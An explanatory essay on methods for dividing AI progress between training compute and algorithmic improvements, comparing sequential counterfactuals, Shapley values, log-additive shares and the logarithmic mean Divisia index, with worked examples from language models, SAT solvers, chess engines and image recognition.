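# Dividing AI progress between compute and algorithms: Shapley values, counterfactuals and logarithmic shares

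## What is being divided when progress is split between compute and algorithms?

In 2012 the best language models struggled to form coherent sentences, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Their successors assist hundreds of millions of people. Developers trained the newer models with far more computation, and they also found better training methods, which produce a better model from the same amount of computation. People who forecast AI progress or think about regulating it want to know how much of the improvement came from each, and the usual answer is a percentage. For language models between 2012 and 2023, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 60 to 95 percent of the gains to increased computation and the rest to algorithms.

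It is hard to determine what percentage of AI progress came from compute and what percentage from algorithms, because bigger budgets and better methods arrived together in the same models. No one spent a 2023 budget on a 2012 algorithm, for example, so we can't observe what the bigger budget would have achieved alone. Dividing the joint improvement requires a rule, and different rules can give different percentages on the same data.

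### The quantities

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second perform 10^24 FLOP in a million seconds (eleven and a half days). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

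The compute count usually covers only a model's own training run. This affects the split when developers use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI points out that the count then omits the large model's compute, making the small model look remarkably efficient.

*Loss* is the usual measure of a language model's error. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Loss is the average, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero because text is never fully predictable. Researchers call the unavoidable part the irreducible loss. The rest is the *reducible loss*, which more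 compute or better algorithms can remove.

The floor has to be estimated, and the estimates vary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a floor of 1.9 for the web text in its experiments, so a model with a loss of 4.2 has a reducible loss of 2.3. Other groups' fits on comparable data range from 1.68 to 2.01. Ho and colleagues mostly leave the floor out of their formula because they can't estimate it well from their data.

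A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of compute, or of model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of Transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) at different sizes and fitted

reducible loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093,

where C is training compute in FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP this gives about 2.8 and at 10^17 about 2.3. Each tenfold increase in compute leaves roughly 81 percent of the reducible loss standing, however much compute the developer already had. Ho and colleagues start from a version with two inputs, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Here E is the irreducible loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens, while A, B, α and β are constants to fit. Compute enters through the approximation C ≈ 6ND.

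*Algorithmic progress* is any change in training method that gives better performance from the same compute. Bengio and colleagues offer GPT-5 as an example: OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of benchmarks, including a set of PhD-level science questions. Such progress can be measured as less compute for the same capability or as more capability for the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimates both. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the first measure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, defining algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. They report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency rose 700-fold.

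The "algorithmic" share of progress can include more than algorithms. Cleaner or better-chosen training data also lower the compute requirement, and Ho and colleagues say their method cannot tell better data from better use of data. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for this reason and suspects that data quality accounts for most of it. The amount of data is usually counted with compute, so a reported "compute share" often includes the effect of more data.

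Researchers compare an algorithmic improvement with compute by converting it into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which the old method's compute must grow to match the new method's performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the gain as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the new method and C′ is the compute the old method would need to reach the same performance. If the old method needs five times the compute, the gain is 5. Estimates can be imprecise. For the switch to the Transformer from earlier architectures, Ho and colleagues get a median of 7.2 with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The gain may also change with the amount of compute, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute rather than a single number.

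*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic efficiency factor. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a method five times as efficient as the reference method counts as 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This puts compute and algorithms on one scale, but it assumes that a better algorithm has exactly the same effect as a larger compute budget.

### Four cells, two of them empty

Take an earlier model and a later one. The later model had more compute and better algorithms. With two factors and two levels of each, there are four possible combinations:

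| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| **Old compute** | the earlier model | no model |
| **New compute** | no model | the later model |

The top-left and bottom-right cells show combinations that occurred. The other two are counterfactual, and any claim about what compute contributed separately from algorithms depends on at least one of them.

Suppose we know only the two historical models, and reducible loss fell from 1 to 0.25 between them. If the old algorithms with the new compute would also have reached 0.25, the extra compute was enough for the whole gain. If they would have stayed at 1, the extra compute achieved nothing without the new algorithms. The two observed losses are consistent with either case, and with any counterfactual loss between 0.25 and 1.

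Adding more historical models is of limited help because scaling and algorithmic improvement happened at the same time. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations, since the two are correlated in their data and hard to separate. Epoch AI notes, for example, that we can't tell from observational data what GPT-4 would have been like with ten times the compute and the techniques of its own day. Occasionally a model comes close to filling an empty cell. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and easily beats it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But such pairs are rare, and this one fills only the top right cell.

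There are two ways to fill in the missing cells of the table. One is to run the missing experiments, usually at small scale, because training an obsolete algorithm on a frontier budget costs a lot and produces a bad model. The other is to assume a formula that implies the missing values. Ho and colleagues did this by fitting a scaling law to some 230 language models, with an added term under which efficiency grows exponentially with the calendar year. The fitted formula predicts the loss for any combination of size, data and year, including combinations that nobody built.

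The counterfactual cells are then only as reliable as the formula, which implies that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. A coauthor of the study has since called this implication clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter.

### A worked example

A made-up case with round numbers shows what the table contains. Between the old model and the new one, compute grows 10,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 100-fold. Reducible loss is effective compute to the power of minus 0.1, in units that make both the old model's effective compute and its reducible loss equal to 1:

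R = (compute × efficiency)^−0.1

With new compute alone, effective compute is 10^4 and R is 10^−0.4, or 0.398. With new algorithms alone, effective compute is 10^2 and R is 10^−0.2, or 0.631. With both, effective compute is 10^6 and R is 10^−0.6, or 0.251.

| Reducible loss | Old algorithms | New algorithms (100×) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old compute** | 1.000 | 0.631 |
| **New compute (10,000×)** | 0.398 | 0.251 |

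The numbers are invented but plausible. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their trend over 2014 to 2023 and estimate an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, against roughly a million-fold growth in physical compute, so compute is the larger factor there too. The exponent of 0.1 is close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers, but the best-known scaling law, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, implies an exponent nearer 0.154 and therefore a loss that falls faster.

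The example is artificial in that all four cells are known. They follow from the formula, where algorithms act only as a multiplier on compute, with the same factor of 100 at every scale. A researcher with historical data would have only the 1.000 and the 0.251, and would have to argue for the other two values.

### The interaction term

The quantity to divide is the total reduction in reducible loss, 1 − 0.251 = 0.749. Starting from the old model, compute alone reduces this loss by 1 − 0.398 = 0.602, and algorithms alone reduce it by 1 − 0.631 = 0.369. These two reductions add up to 0.971, which is more than the total.

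The difference is the *interaction term*, the joint gain minus the sum of the gains that each factor brings alone:

0.749 − 0.602 − 0.369 = −0.222

A positive value would mean that the two factors reduce loss by more together than the sum of their separate reductions, while a negative value means that they partly replace each other, with each removing some loss that the other would have removed anyway. The new algorithms reduce loss by 0.369 on the old compute budget but by only 0.398 − 0.251 = 0.147 on the new one, a shortfall of 0.222. This is because the additional compute has already removed much of the loss they would have removed. The additional compute reduces loss by 0.602 under the old algorithms and by 0.380 under the new ones, which is also a shortfall of 0.222.

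In the formula, each factor removes a fixed fraction of the reducible loss present when it is applied. Compute removes 60.2 percent and algorithms remove 36.9 percent. Adding these percentages double-counts the part that both would remove, which is 0.602 × 0.369 = 0.222. A steeper scaling law makes the overlap larger, and with the exponent of 0.154 the interaction would be −0.385.

These results depend on measuring progress by reducible loss. Suppose we instead measure whether a model can do a certain task, and it can do so only when its reducible loss is below 0.3. In the same table, the models with one new factor fail, at 0.398 and 0.631, and only the model with both succeeds. Each factor alone adds 0 and the two together add 1, so the interaction is +1. The technology is the same in both cases, so "compute and algorithms are substitutes" is a claim about the measure of progress as well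 as about AI. A split of the reduction in loss also has to assign the 0.222 somewhere, and attribution methods differ largely in where they assign it.

### Who uses compute shares

Forecasters need some way to split progress between compute and algorithms because compute may not keep growing at its recent pace. Bengio and colleagues note that if investment in scaling falls short, further gains will depend more heavily on algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models an AI agent's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The model treats time horizon as a function of effective compute and uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending. In the model, agents reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability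 seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Part of that delay comes from the model's additional assumption that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute for experiments.

Economists have begun to use shares too. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) studies professionals who used language models for consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. It attributes 56 percent of the time saved by successive models to compute and 44 percent to algorithms. The algorithmic share is whatever the growth in compute did not account for, and it also includes what users learned along the way.

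The other main use is judging limits on compute. Some proposals for governing AI would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a threshold meant to block that capability has to come down over time. After three years, an unchanged threshold would allow 27 times as much effective compute as on the day it took effect at the low end of these estimates, and 216,000 times as much at the high end.

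The same limits might also slow algorithmic progress. In an earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett concluded that only very tight caps would slow it dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues think a substantial effect is more likely, because the most important algorithms of the past decade may have needed large amounts of compute to show their advantage.

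## What do old algorithms achieve with new compute, and new algorithms with old compute?

The simplest way to assign the 0.222 is a sequential counterfactual, which goes from the old model to the new one by changing one factor at a time and credits each factor with the gain from its own step. The model in between falls in one of the two empty cells, and the credit each factor gets depends on which.

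In the running example, adding the new compute first lowers reducible loss by 0.602, and switching to the new algorithms then lowers it by another 0.147. In this order, compute gets 80.4 percent of the total reduction of 0.749.

In the reverse order, the new algorithms lower loss by 0.369 and the extra compute then lowers it by another 0.380, so compute's share is 50.7 percent.

| Order | Compute share | Algorithm share |
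|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Algorithms first | 50.7% | 49.3% |

Compute's share changes by 29.7 points between the two orders, which is the interaction term as a share of the total gain (0.222 out of 0.749). When the factors overlap, whichever is counted first is credited with the overlap. Measuring each factor from the old model, as if each came first, gives 80.4 plus 49.3, or 130 percent of the real gain. Starting from the new model and removing each factor separately gives 70 percent. With three factors there are six possible orders. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) splits progress between compute, data and algorithms and averages over all six, which gives the Shapley value.

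Adding compute first measures what a much larger budget would have achieved with the old algorithms. The remaining 19.6 percent is what a developer would lose today by keeping the hardware and going back to those algorithms. Adding algorithms first measures what research would have achieved on a fixed budget. The remaining 50.7 percent is what would be lost by removing the extra compute and keeping the new algorithms, which is close to what a regulator considering a cap on compute would want to know. Neither order matches history, because developers added some of both every year.

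Compute leads algorithms by 31.1 points whether we measure each factor's contribution as if it were added first (80.4 to 49.3) or last (50.7 to 19.6). The lead is the same because in both cases it comes from the difference between the two counterfactual cells, 0.631 for old algorithms with new compute and 0.398 for new algorithms with old compute. Measuring only those two cells is therefore enough to determine which factor contributed more, but not each factor's share.

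### Old solvers on new machines

Computer scientists have run this kind of swap on problems much older than language modelling. One is propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 server with three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 Pentium III machine. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. SAT solvers like these aren't trained, so "compute" here means how much a processor can do in 900 seconds.

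They also ran the old algorithms with old compute and the new algorithms with new compute, so all four cells are known. The table counts the problems that at least one of a team's three solvers could solve.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| **1999 machine** | 87 | 124 |
| **2019 machine** | 124 | 198 |

The team of new solvers on the old machine and the team of old solvers on the new machine each solved 124 problems. Individually, the new solvers did somewhat better, averaging 94 problems against 80, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

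Better hardware alone adds 37 problems, better solvers alone add 37, and the two together add 111. The interaction term is therefore +37, opposite in sign to the one in the running example. Whichever factor is added first gets a third of the gain and whichever is added last gets two thirds, so the tie doesn't mean that each factor brought half of it. The gap is wider in the averages per solver, where hardware gets 20 percent of the gain if it is added first and 70 percent if it is added last.

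Part of this comes from counting the problems solved within a time limit, which is a pass-or-fail test. The previous section's pass-or-fail task had a positive interaction too. The choice of problems also matters. The researchers rejected one set because modern solvers found it almost trivial, and another because many of its problems wouldn't fit on the old machine. On the chosen set, the new solvers on the new machine solve nearly all 200 problems, so a harder set would probably have shown a larger interaction.

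Solvers also differ in how much they gain from new hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

Linear programming is another old test case. A linear program maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and a mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) estimates that hardware became about 20 times faster over the period, while algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. It multiplies these factors to get total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the total, but multiplying assumes that a new machine speeds up old and new code equally. The results for Grasp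 and Siege show that this can be far from true.

### Chess

Chess engines are convenient for this comparison because old versions still run and all of them can be rated on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed comparing an old engine and a new one in two ways. The first runs the old engine on the hardware of its day and finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and finds how much compute the old engine needs to keep up. In his made-up example, the new engine needs 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware, so the new engine would be 100 times better by the first measure and 10,000 times better by the second.

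A natural interpretation of the gap between those two numbers is that it reflects the new engine's advantage from being designed for bigger computers, which the old engine wasn't built to use. On this interpretation, the match on old hardware measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for, and the match on new hardware includes both that improvement and the design advantage.

According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the chess engine Stockfish 8 plays at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions and still reaches about 3,000 with the compute of a 1997 desktop computer. Stockfish 8 could therefore have beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov on a desktop in 1997, the year IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

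*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tests Stockfish 3, from 2013, with the eightfold speed-up that eight years of better processors had brought. The engine gained 189 points. It needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. All the games were 30 seconds or less.

The estimate that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress comes from dividing the 189 by the rating gap between the two engines, which is 379 points on one public list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. I think this denominator is wrong, or at least incomplete.

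Those gaps appear to compare the two engines at equal speed, so they measure only the gain from better software, and the gain from faster processors must be added. If Stockfish 13 also gains 189 points from the eightfold speed-up, compute's share drops to between 23 and 33 percent. This fits the 32-fold result better, since that result makes the software gain worth four times as much compute as the new processors supplied.

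The balance may be different over a longer history. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 study in which Tom Adamczewski found hardware roughly twice as important as software for progress in computer chess.

### A 1989 neural network with modern methods

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and improved it with methods that its designers didn't have. The original data no longer exist, so he drew a similar set of 7,291 training images from a later collection. His copy of the old network misread 82 of 2,007 test images. With a modern loss function and optimiser, slightly shifted copies of the training images, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), it misread 32.

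The improved network trained on the same data but needed 80 passes over them instead of 23, which made training almost four times as long. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless describe the improvement as a gain without additional compute or data. Even a deliberate experiment can easily include some new compute in the cell for old compute.

Karpathy also tried a training set about seven times as large, which fills in a complete table with data in the place of compute:

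| Test images misread | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| **7,291 training images** | 82 | 32 |
| **50,000 training images** | 54 | 24 |

New methods alone remove 50 errors, more data alone removes 28, and the two together remove 58. More data accounts for 48 percent of the gain if it is added first and 14 percent if it is added last. The overlap makes sense because dropout, shifted images and a larger training set all keep a network from memorising its training examples.

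### Fixing the performance and counting the compute

Most of these experiments fix the inputs and compare the results. A third variant of the counterfactual fixes a performance threshold and compares the compute each method needs to reach it. The result, such as the 32-fold figure for Stockfish 3, is a compute-equivalent gain.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in deep learning. On the ImageNet test, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. They trained each later network until it matched this accuracy and counted the operations. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute requirement had halved about every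 16 months. They estimate that Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) delivered a factor of 11 over the same years.

The factor of 44 depends on when AlexNet's developers stopped training it. They trained it for 90 passes over the data, but it had reached 78.8 percent after 62. If they had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a factor of 30.

In the running example, the choice of threshold makes no difference because the example assumes that the new algorithms reduce the compute requirement by the same factor at every scale. The new algorithms reach the old model's loss of 1.000 with a hundredth of the old compute, and the old algorithms reach the new model's loss of 0.251 with a hundred times the new compute. For real algorithms, the factor may vary with scale. Erdil and Besiroglu used a model fitted to 124 image classifiers to estimate how fast the compute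 requirement falls at different accuracy thresholds. Their accuracy measure is stricter than the one in the AlexNet comparison, since it counts only the network's first guess.

| Accuracy to reach | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

Algorithms become about 2.9 times as efficient each year if the halving time is 7.72 months, and almost 250,000 times as efficient if it is 0.67 months. Every row uses the same data and fitted model.

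The choice of threshold affects the halving time most near the best current performance. Between 60 and 80 percent the halving time barely changes, and Hernandez and Brown, who had worried about this problem, found 16 months at AlexNet's level and 17 at the level of a stronger network from 2015. So a threshold well below the best current performance gives a fairly stable answer, at least for image recognition, but people usually ask about the best current performance.

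### When the old method never gets there

By Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimates, a 2012 method trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images could never reach 88 percent accuracy, however much compute it used. Their model treats accuracy as the product of a compute term and a data term, each between 0 and 1. Unlimited compute raises the compute term to 1 but doesn't change the data term, which is about 0.86 for this method and dataset. Even with unlimited compute, reaching 88 percent would take nearly 28 times as many images. These figures are extrapolations, and the paper warns against trusting the model far outside its data, but in the model the data would limit accuracy even if the exact numbers were different.

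In such a case the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value, and a threshold comparison would give algorithms all the credit. The sequential split still works. If the old algorithms in the running example followed the formula down to a loss of 0.3 and then stopped improving, they would still reach 0.398 with the new compute, so the four cells and both sets of shares would not change. The only difference is that no amount of compute would get them to 0.251.

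More often, the old method could solve the problem in principle but would take too long. Koch and colleagues say their speed-ups considerably underestimate algorithmic progress, because modern codes solve many problems in seconds that the old codes can't solve in any reasonable time. An earlier benchmark covering 21 years of commercial mixed-integer solvers, which Hernandez and Brown discuss, had the same difficulty. If a solver hadn't finished after 30,000 seconds, the benchmark recorded its time as 30,000 seconds. This happened mostly to the early, weak solvers and made them look faster than they were.

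A chess experiment had a similar problem. It matched Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against Stockfish on a modern machine. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, which doesn't show how much weaker it was. Based on the gap between their published ratings, the experimenter expected one draw in about 2,200 games.

Hernandez and Brown think the same effect makes their own factor of 44 too low as a measure of algorithmic progress. The factor starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out how much compute earlier methods would have needed to match AlexNet. They guess that DQN, an early system that learned to play video games, could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well. For cases like these they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute, because a single ratio may be astronomical and mean little.

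### Who tunes the old method?

Training a neural network involves many settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), and good values at one scale may be bad at another. An old method may do badly at a new scale because nobody has looked for its best settings there, in which case the counterfactual cell understates what the method can do. If poor settings left the old algorithms at a loss of 0.5 with the new compute, when good ones would reach 0.398, compute's first-in share would fall from 80.4 to 67 percent and algorithms' share would rise by the same amount. The same doubt applies to any attempt to run LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, at larger scale.

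New methods can also be poorly tuned for old conditions. Hernandez and Brown found that many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass through the training data, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Smoothing the schedule often increased the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 and hardly changed the final accuracy. In the SAT contest, the solver that had won the 2019 competition solved 195 problems on the new machine, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that strong tuning to modern hardware contributed.

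Their experiment includes a partial check on this, using SAT solvers from several eras that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in one uniform style, without special hardware tricks. With a preprocessing step that simplifies the formula first, his older type of solver goes from 4 problems on the 1999 machine to 45 on the 2019 one, and his newer type goes from 31 to 104. Hardware alone adds 41 and the better algorithm alone adds 27, so hardware comes out ahead. Without preprocessing, the older type solves 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while the newer type goes from 31 to 98, so the algorithm comes out well ahead. Even with uniform code and a single set of problems, which factor mattered more depends on whether the formulas are preprocessed.

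Anyone estimating what old algorithms would achieve with new compute must also decide how much tuning to allow. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up the 2012 models with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody can observe it. Such a team would surely have invented things along the way, including some of the algorithms whose contribution we are trying to measure.

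## When do the contributions of compute and algorithms simply add?

In the running example, compute's share is 80.4 percent if we add compute first and 50.7 percent if we add it last. The order stops mattering if we measure progress by effective compute and count it in factors of ten. From the old model to the new one, physical compute grew by four factors of ten and algorithmic efficiency by two, so effective compute grew by six. Compute supplied four of the six, or 66.7 percent, whichever we add first.

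This is the log-additive decomposition. It needs only two growth factors, so it is quick to apply. But the growth factor for efficiency still depends on a combination of compute and algorithms that was not observed, because it measures how much more compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the new ones.

### Turning a product into a sum

Write C for physical training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that performance depends on them only through their product, effective compute. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

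ln(C × A) = ln C + ln A

If compute grows by a factor g_C and efficiency by a factor g_A, the logarithm of effective compute rises by ln g_C + ln g_A, and

compute share = ln g_C / (ln g_C + ln g_A)

Any logarithm base gives the same share. The interaction term is zero because new compute adds ln g_C under both the old and the new algorithms.

When compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow exponentially, their doubling times are enough to calculate each one's share of progress. If compute doubles every T_C months and efficiency every T_A months, compute's share is T_A / (T_A + T_C). For example, if compute doubles every 5 months and efficiency every 10, compute's share is 10/15, or 66.7 percent.

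Logarithmic shares can also be subdivided. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute this way, using 63 frontier models released since 2018. The number of chips per training run grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Dividing the logarithm of each growth factor by the sum of the three logarithms gives shares of roughly 40, 33 and 27 percent. Algorithms' share of overall progress stays the same however finely we divide compute.

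The number of operations is, almost by definition, the number of chips times their speed times the time they run, apart from the time they spend idle. No such identity connects compute with algorithms, so the claim that their effects multiply is a hypothesis.

### What the hypothesis requires

For the contributions to add, a better algorithm has to multiply effective compute by the same factor, A, at every scale. Epoch AI illustrates this by plotting capability against the logarithm of training compute, with one line for each generation of algorithms. A better algorithm shifts the line left by ln A without changing its slope.

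Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms of elasticities, the percentage change in capability from a 1 percent change in an input. If capability depends only on the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, 1 percent more efficiency raises capability as much as 1 percent more compute. They point out that this equality fails if algorithms improve faster at some scales than at others.

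Suppose the compute budget grew 10,000-fold, and the new algorithms were 10 times as efficient as the old ones on the old budget and 100 times as efficient on the new one. Measured by the compute the old algorithms would need to match the result, new compute alone would bring four factors of ten, new algorithms alone one, and both together six. The interaction is then +1 even in logarithms, so compute's share is 66.7 percent if it is added first and 83.3 percent if it is added last. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, so this can happen in practice.

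The log-additive split also requires measuring progress by the logarithm of effective compute. But people care about a model's errors or the tasks it can finish, and when we measure progress by those, the contributions of compute and algorithms interact.

The time horizon is a good example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fits one line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute and another relating the logarithm of time horizon to capability. Together, the lines imply that the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power of about 0.62, the product of their slopes. The table applies this to the running example, assuming the old model has a horizon of one minute.

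| Measure of progress | Compute alone | Algorithms alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, in factors of ten | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Reduction in reducible loss | 0.602 | 0.369 | 0.749 | −0.222 |
| Minutes added to the time horizon | 301 | 16 | 5,247 | +4,930 |

The algorithms behave identically in all three rows. When progress is measured in minutes, compute's share is about 6 percent if compute is changed first and 99.7 percent if it is changed last, so a sequential counterfactual is nearly useless for this measure.

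### Many small steps

Developers increased compute and improved algorithms every year, so a more realistic calculation divides the running example's history into equal rounds and applies the sequential method within each one. With two rounds, for instance, compute grows 100-fold and efficiency 10-fold in each round.

| Number of rounds | Compute share of loss reduction, compute first in each round | Compute share, algorithms first in each round |
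|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 74.0% | 58.8% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.5% |

Both columns converge on 66.7 percent. When the steps are small, each factor removes little of the loss that the other would have removed, so the overlap within each round shrinks towards zero.

With infinitely many rounds the sum becomes an integral along the path that history took:

change in R = ∫ (∂R/∂ln C) d ln C + ∫ (∂R/∂ln A) d ln A

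The first integral is compute's contribution and the second is algorithms'. In the example, both derivatives equal −0.1 × R. The logarithm of compute grows twice as fast as the logarithm of efficiency, so compute removes twice as much loss as algorithms do at every moment. Of the total reduction of 0.749, compute contributes 0.499 and algorithms contribute 0.250.

This argument doesn't depend on the particular scaling law. For any outcome that depends only on effective compute, the two derivatives are equal, and steady growth gives the logarithmic share. The time horizon in minutes also splits 66.7 to 33.3 along this path.

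Economists call this kind of path integral a Divisia index, after François Divisia, who analysed it in 1926. They use discrete approximations to it in productivity statistics to combine inputs as different as hours of labour and machinery.

The path that compute and efficiency take between the endpoints affects their shares of every outcome except the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose compute grew 1,000-fold and efficiency about 3-fold in the first half of the period, and compute grew 10-fold and efficiency about 32-fold in the second. The endpoints are the same as before, but compute's share of the loss reduction rises to 73.8 percent, because more of the reduction happened in the first half, when compute was growing faster. Ho and colleagues show that physical compute for language models rose sharply around 2018 and 2019 before growth returned to its earlier rates, so steady growth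 is only an approximation.

### The log-mean formula

Analysts often know only the start and the end. The logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI), a standard tool in energy research, needs nothing else. For a quantity V that is the product of several factors, the contribution of a factor x is

contribution of x = L × ln(x₁/x₀), where L = (V₁ − V₀) / (ln V₁ − ln V₀)

L is the logarithmic mean of the starting and final values. The logarithmic changes of all the factors add up to ln(V₁/V₀), and multiplying that by L gives V₁ − V₀, so the contributions always account for the whole change.

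In the running example, reducible loss is the product of C^−0.1 and A^−0.1, and L is 0.749/1.382, or 0.542. Along the steady path, compute contributes 0.542 × ln 0.398 = −0.499 and algorithms contribute 0.542 × ln 0.631 = −0.250.

The formula therefore removes the overlap of 0.222 by subtracting 0.103 from what compute would achieve alone and 0.119 from what algorithms would achieve alone.

Reversing the direction of time changes only the signs of the contributions. *Empirical Analysis of Carbon Emission Accounting and Influencing Factors of Energy Consumption in China* gives this property as a reason for using the method. Sequential counterfactuals lack it, since adding compute first to the old model lowers the loss by 0.602, while removing compute first from the new model raises it by only 0.380.

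The formula works for any product. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies it to loan losses, which are the product of the amount outstanding at default, the probability of default and the fraction the lender loses. The formula splits the gap between forecast and actual losses into one part for each factor. When there is only one product to track, analysts can also express the result as a ratio, which doesn't require the logarithmic mean, as in *LMDI Decomposition Analysis of E-Waste Generation in the ASEAN*. For effective compute, that ratio is 10^6 = 10^4 × 10^2.

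A split can leave no remainder because of how its terms are defined, so the absence of a remainder isn't evidence that the split is right. *What Drives Energy Use?* (2026), for example, divides the change in household energy use per person between floor area, climate and "intensity", defined as whatever floor area and climate don't explain. The three contributions therefore have to add up to the total change.

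Algorithmic efficiency often has the same role in AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* attributes 44 percent of the time savings to algorithms as a remainder, and compares this share to the Solow residual, the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Calculating a share as a remainder makes the shares add up exactly, even if algorithms don't act as a multiplier.

### The 22,000-fold figure

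Ho and colleagues used logarithmic shares for language models between 2014 and 2023. Across the versions of their statistical model, the median time for the compute requirement to halve was 7.5 months. Nine years contain 14.4 such halvings, hence their 22,000-fold efficiency gain (2^14.4). Physical compute grew a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold, with "slightly under two-thirds" of the scaling due to physical compute.

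The formula gives a slightly lower share. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8 and that of 22,000 is 10.0, so compute's share is 13.8/23.8, or 58 percent. However, the paper's figures for the growth in compute are inconsistent. A chart in the conference version shows 17-million-fold growth, but the text cites a doubling time of roughly six months, which would give only 262,000-fold.

| Growth in physical compute, 2014–2023 | Compute share, with 22,000-fold from algorithms |
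|---|---|
| 262,000-fold | 56% |
| 1 million-fold | 58% |
| 17 million-fold | 62% |

A 65-fold disagreement about compute moves the share by only seven points because logarithms compress large factors. The halving time matters much more. Its 95 percent interval runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, which gives compute shares from 24 to 81 percent if compute grows a million-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very short halving times.

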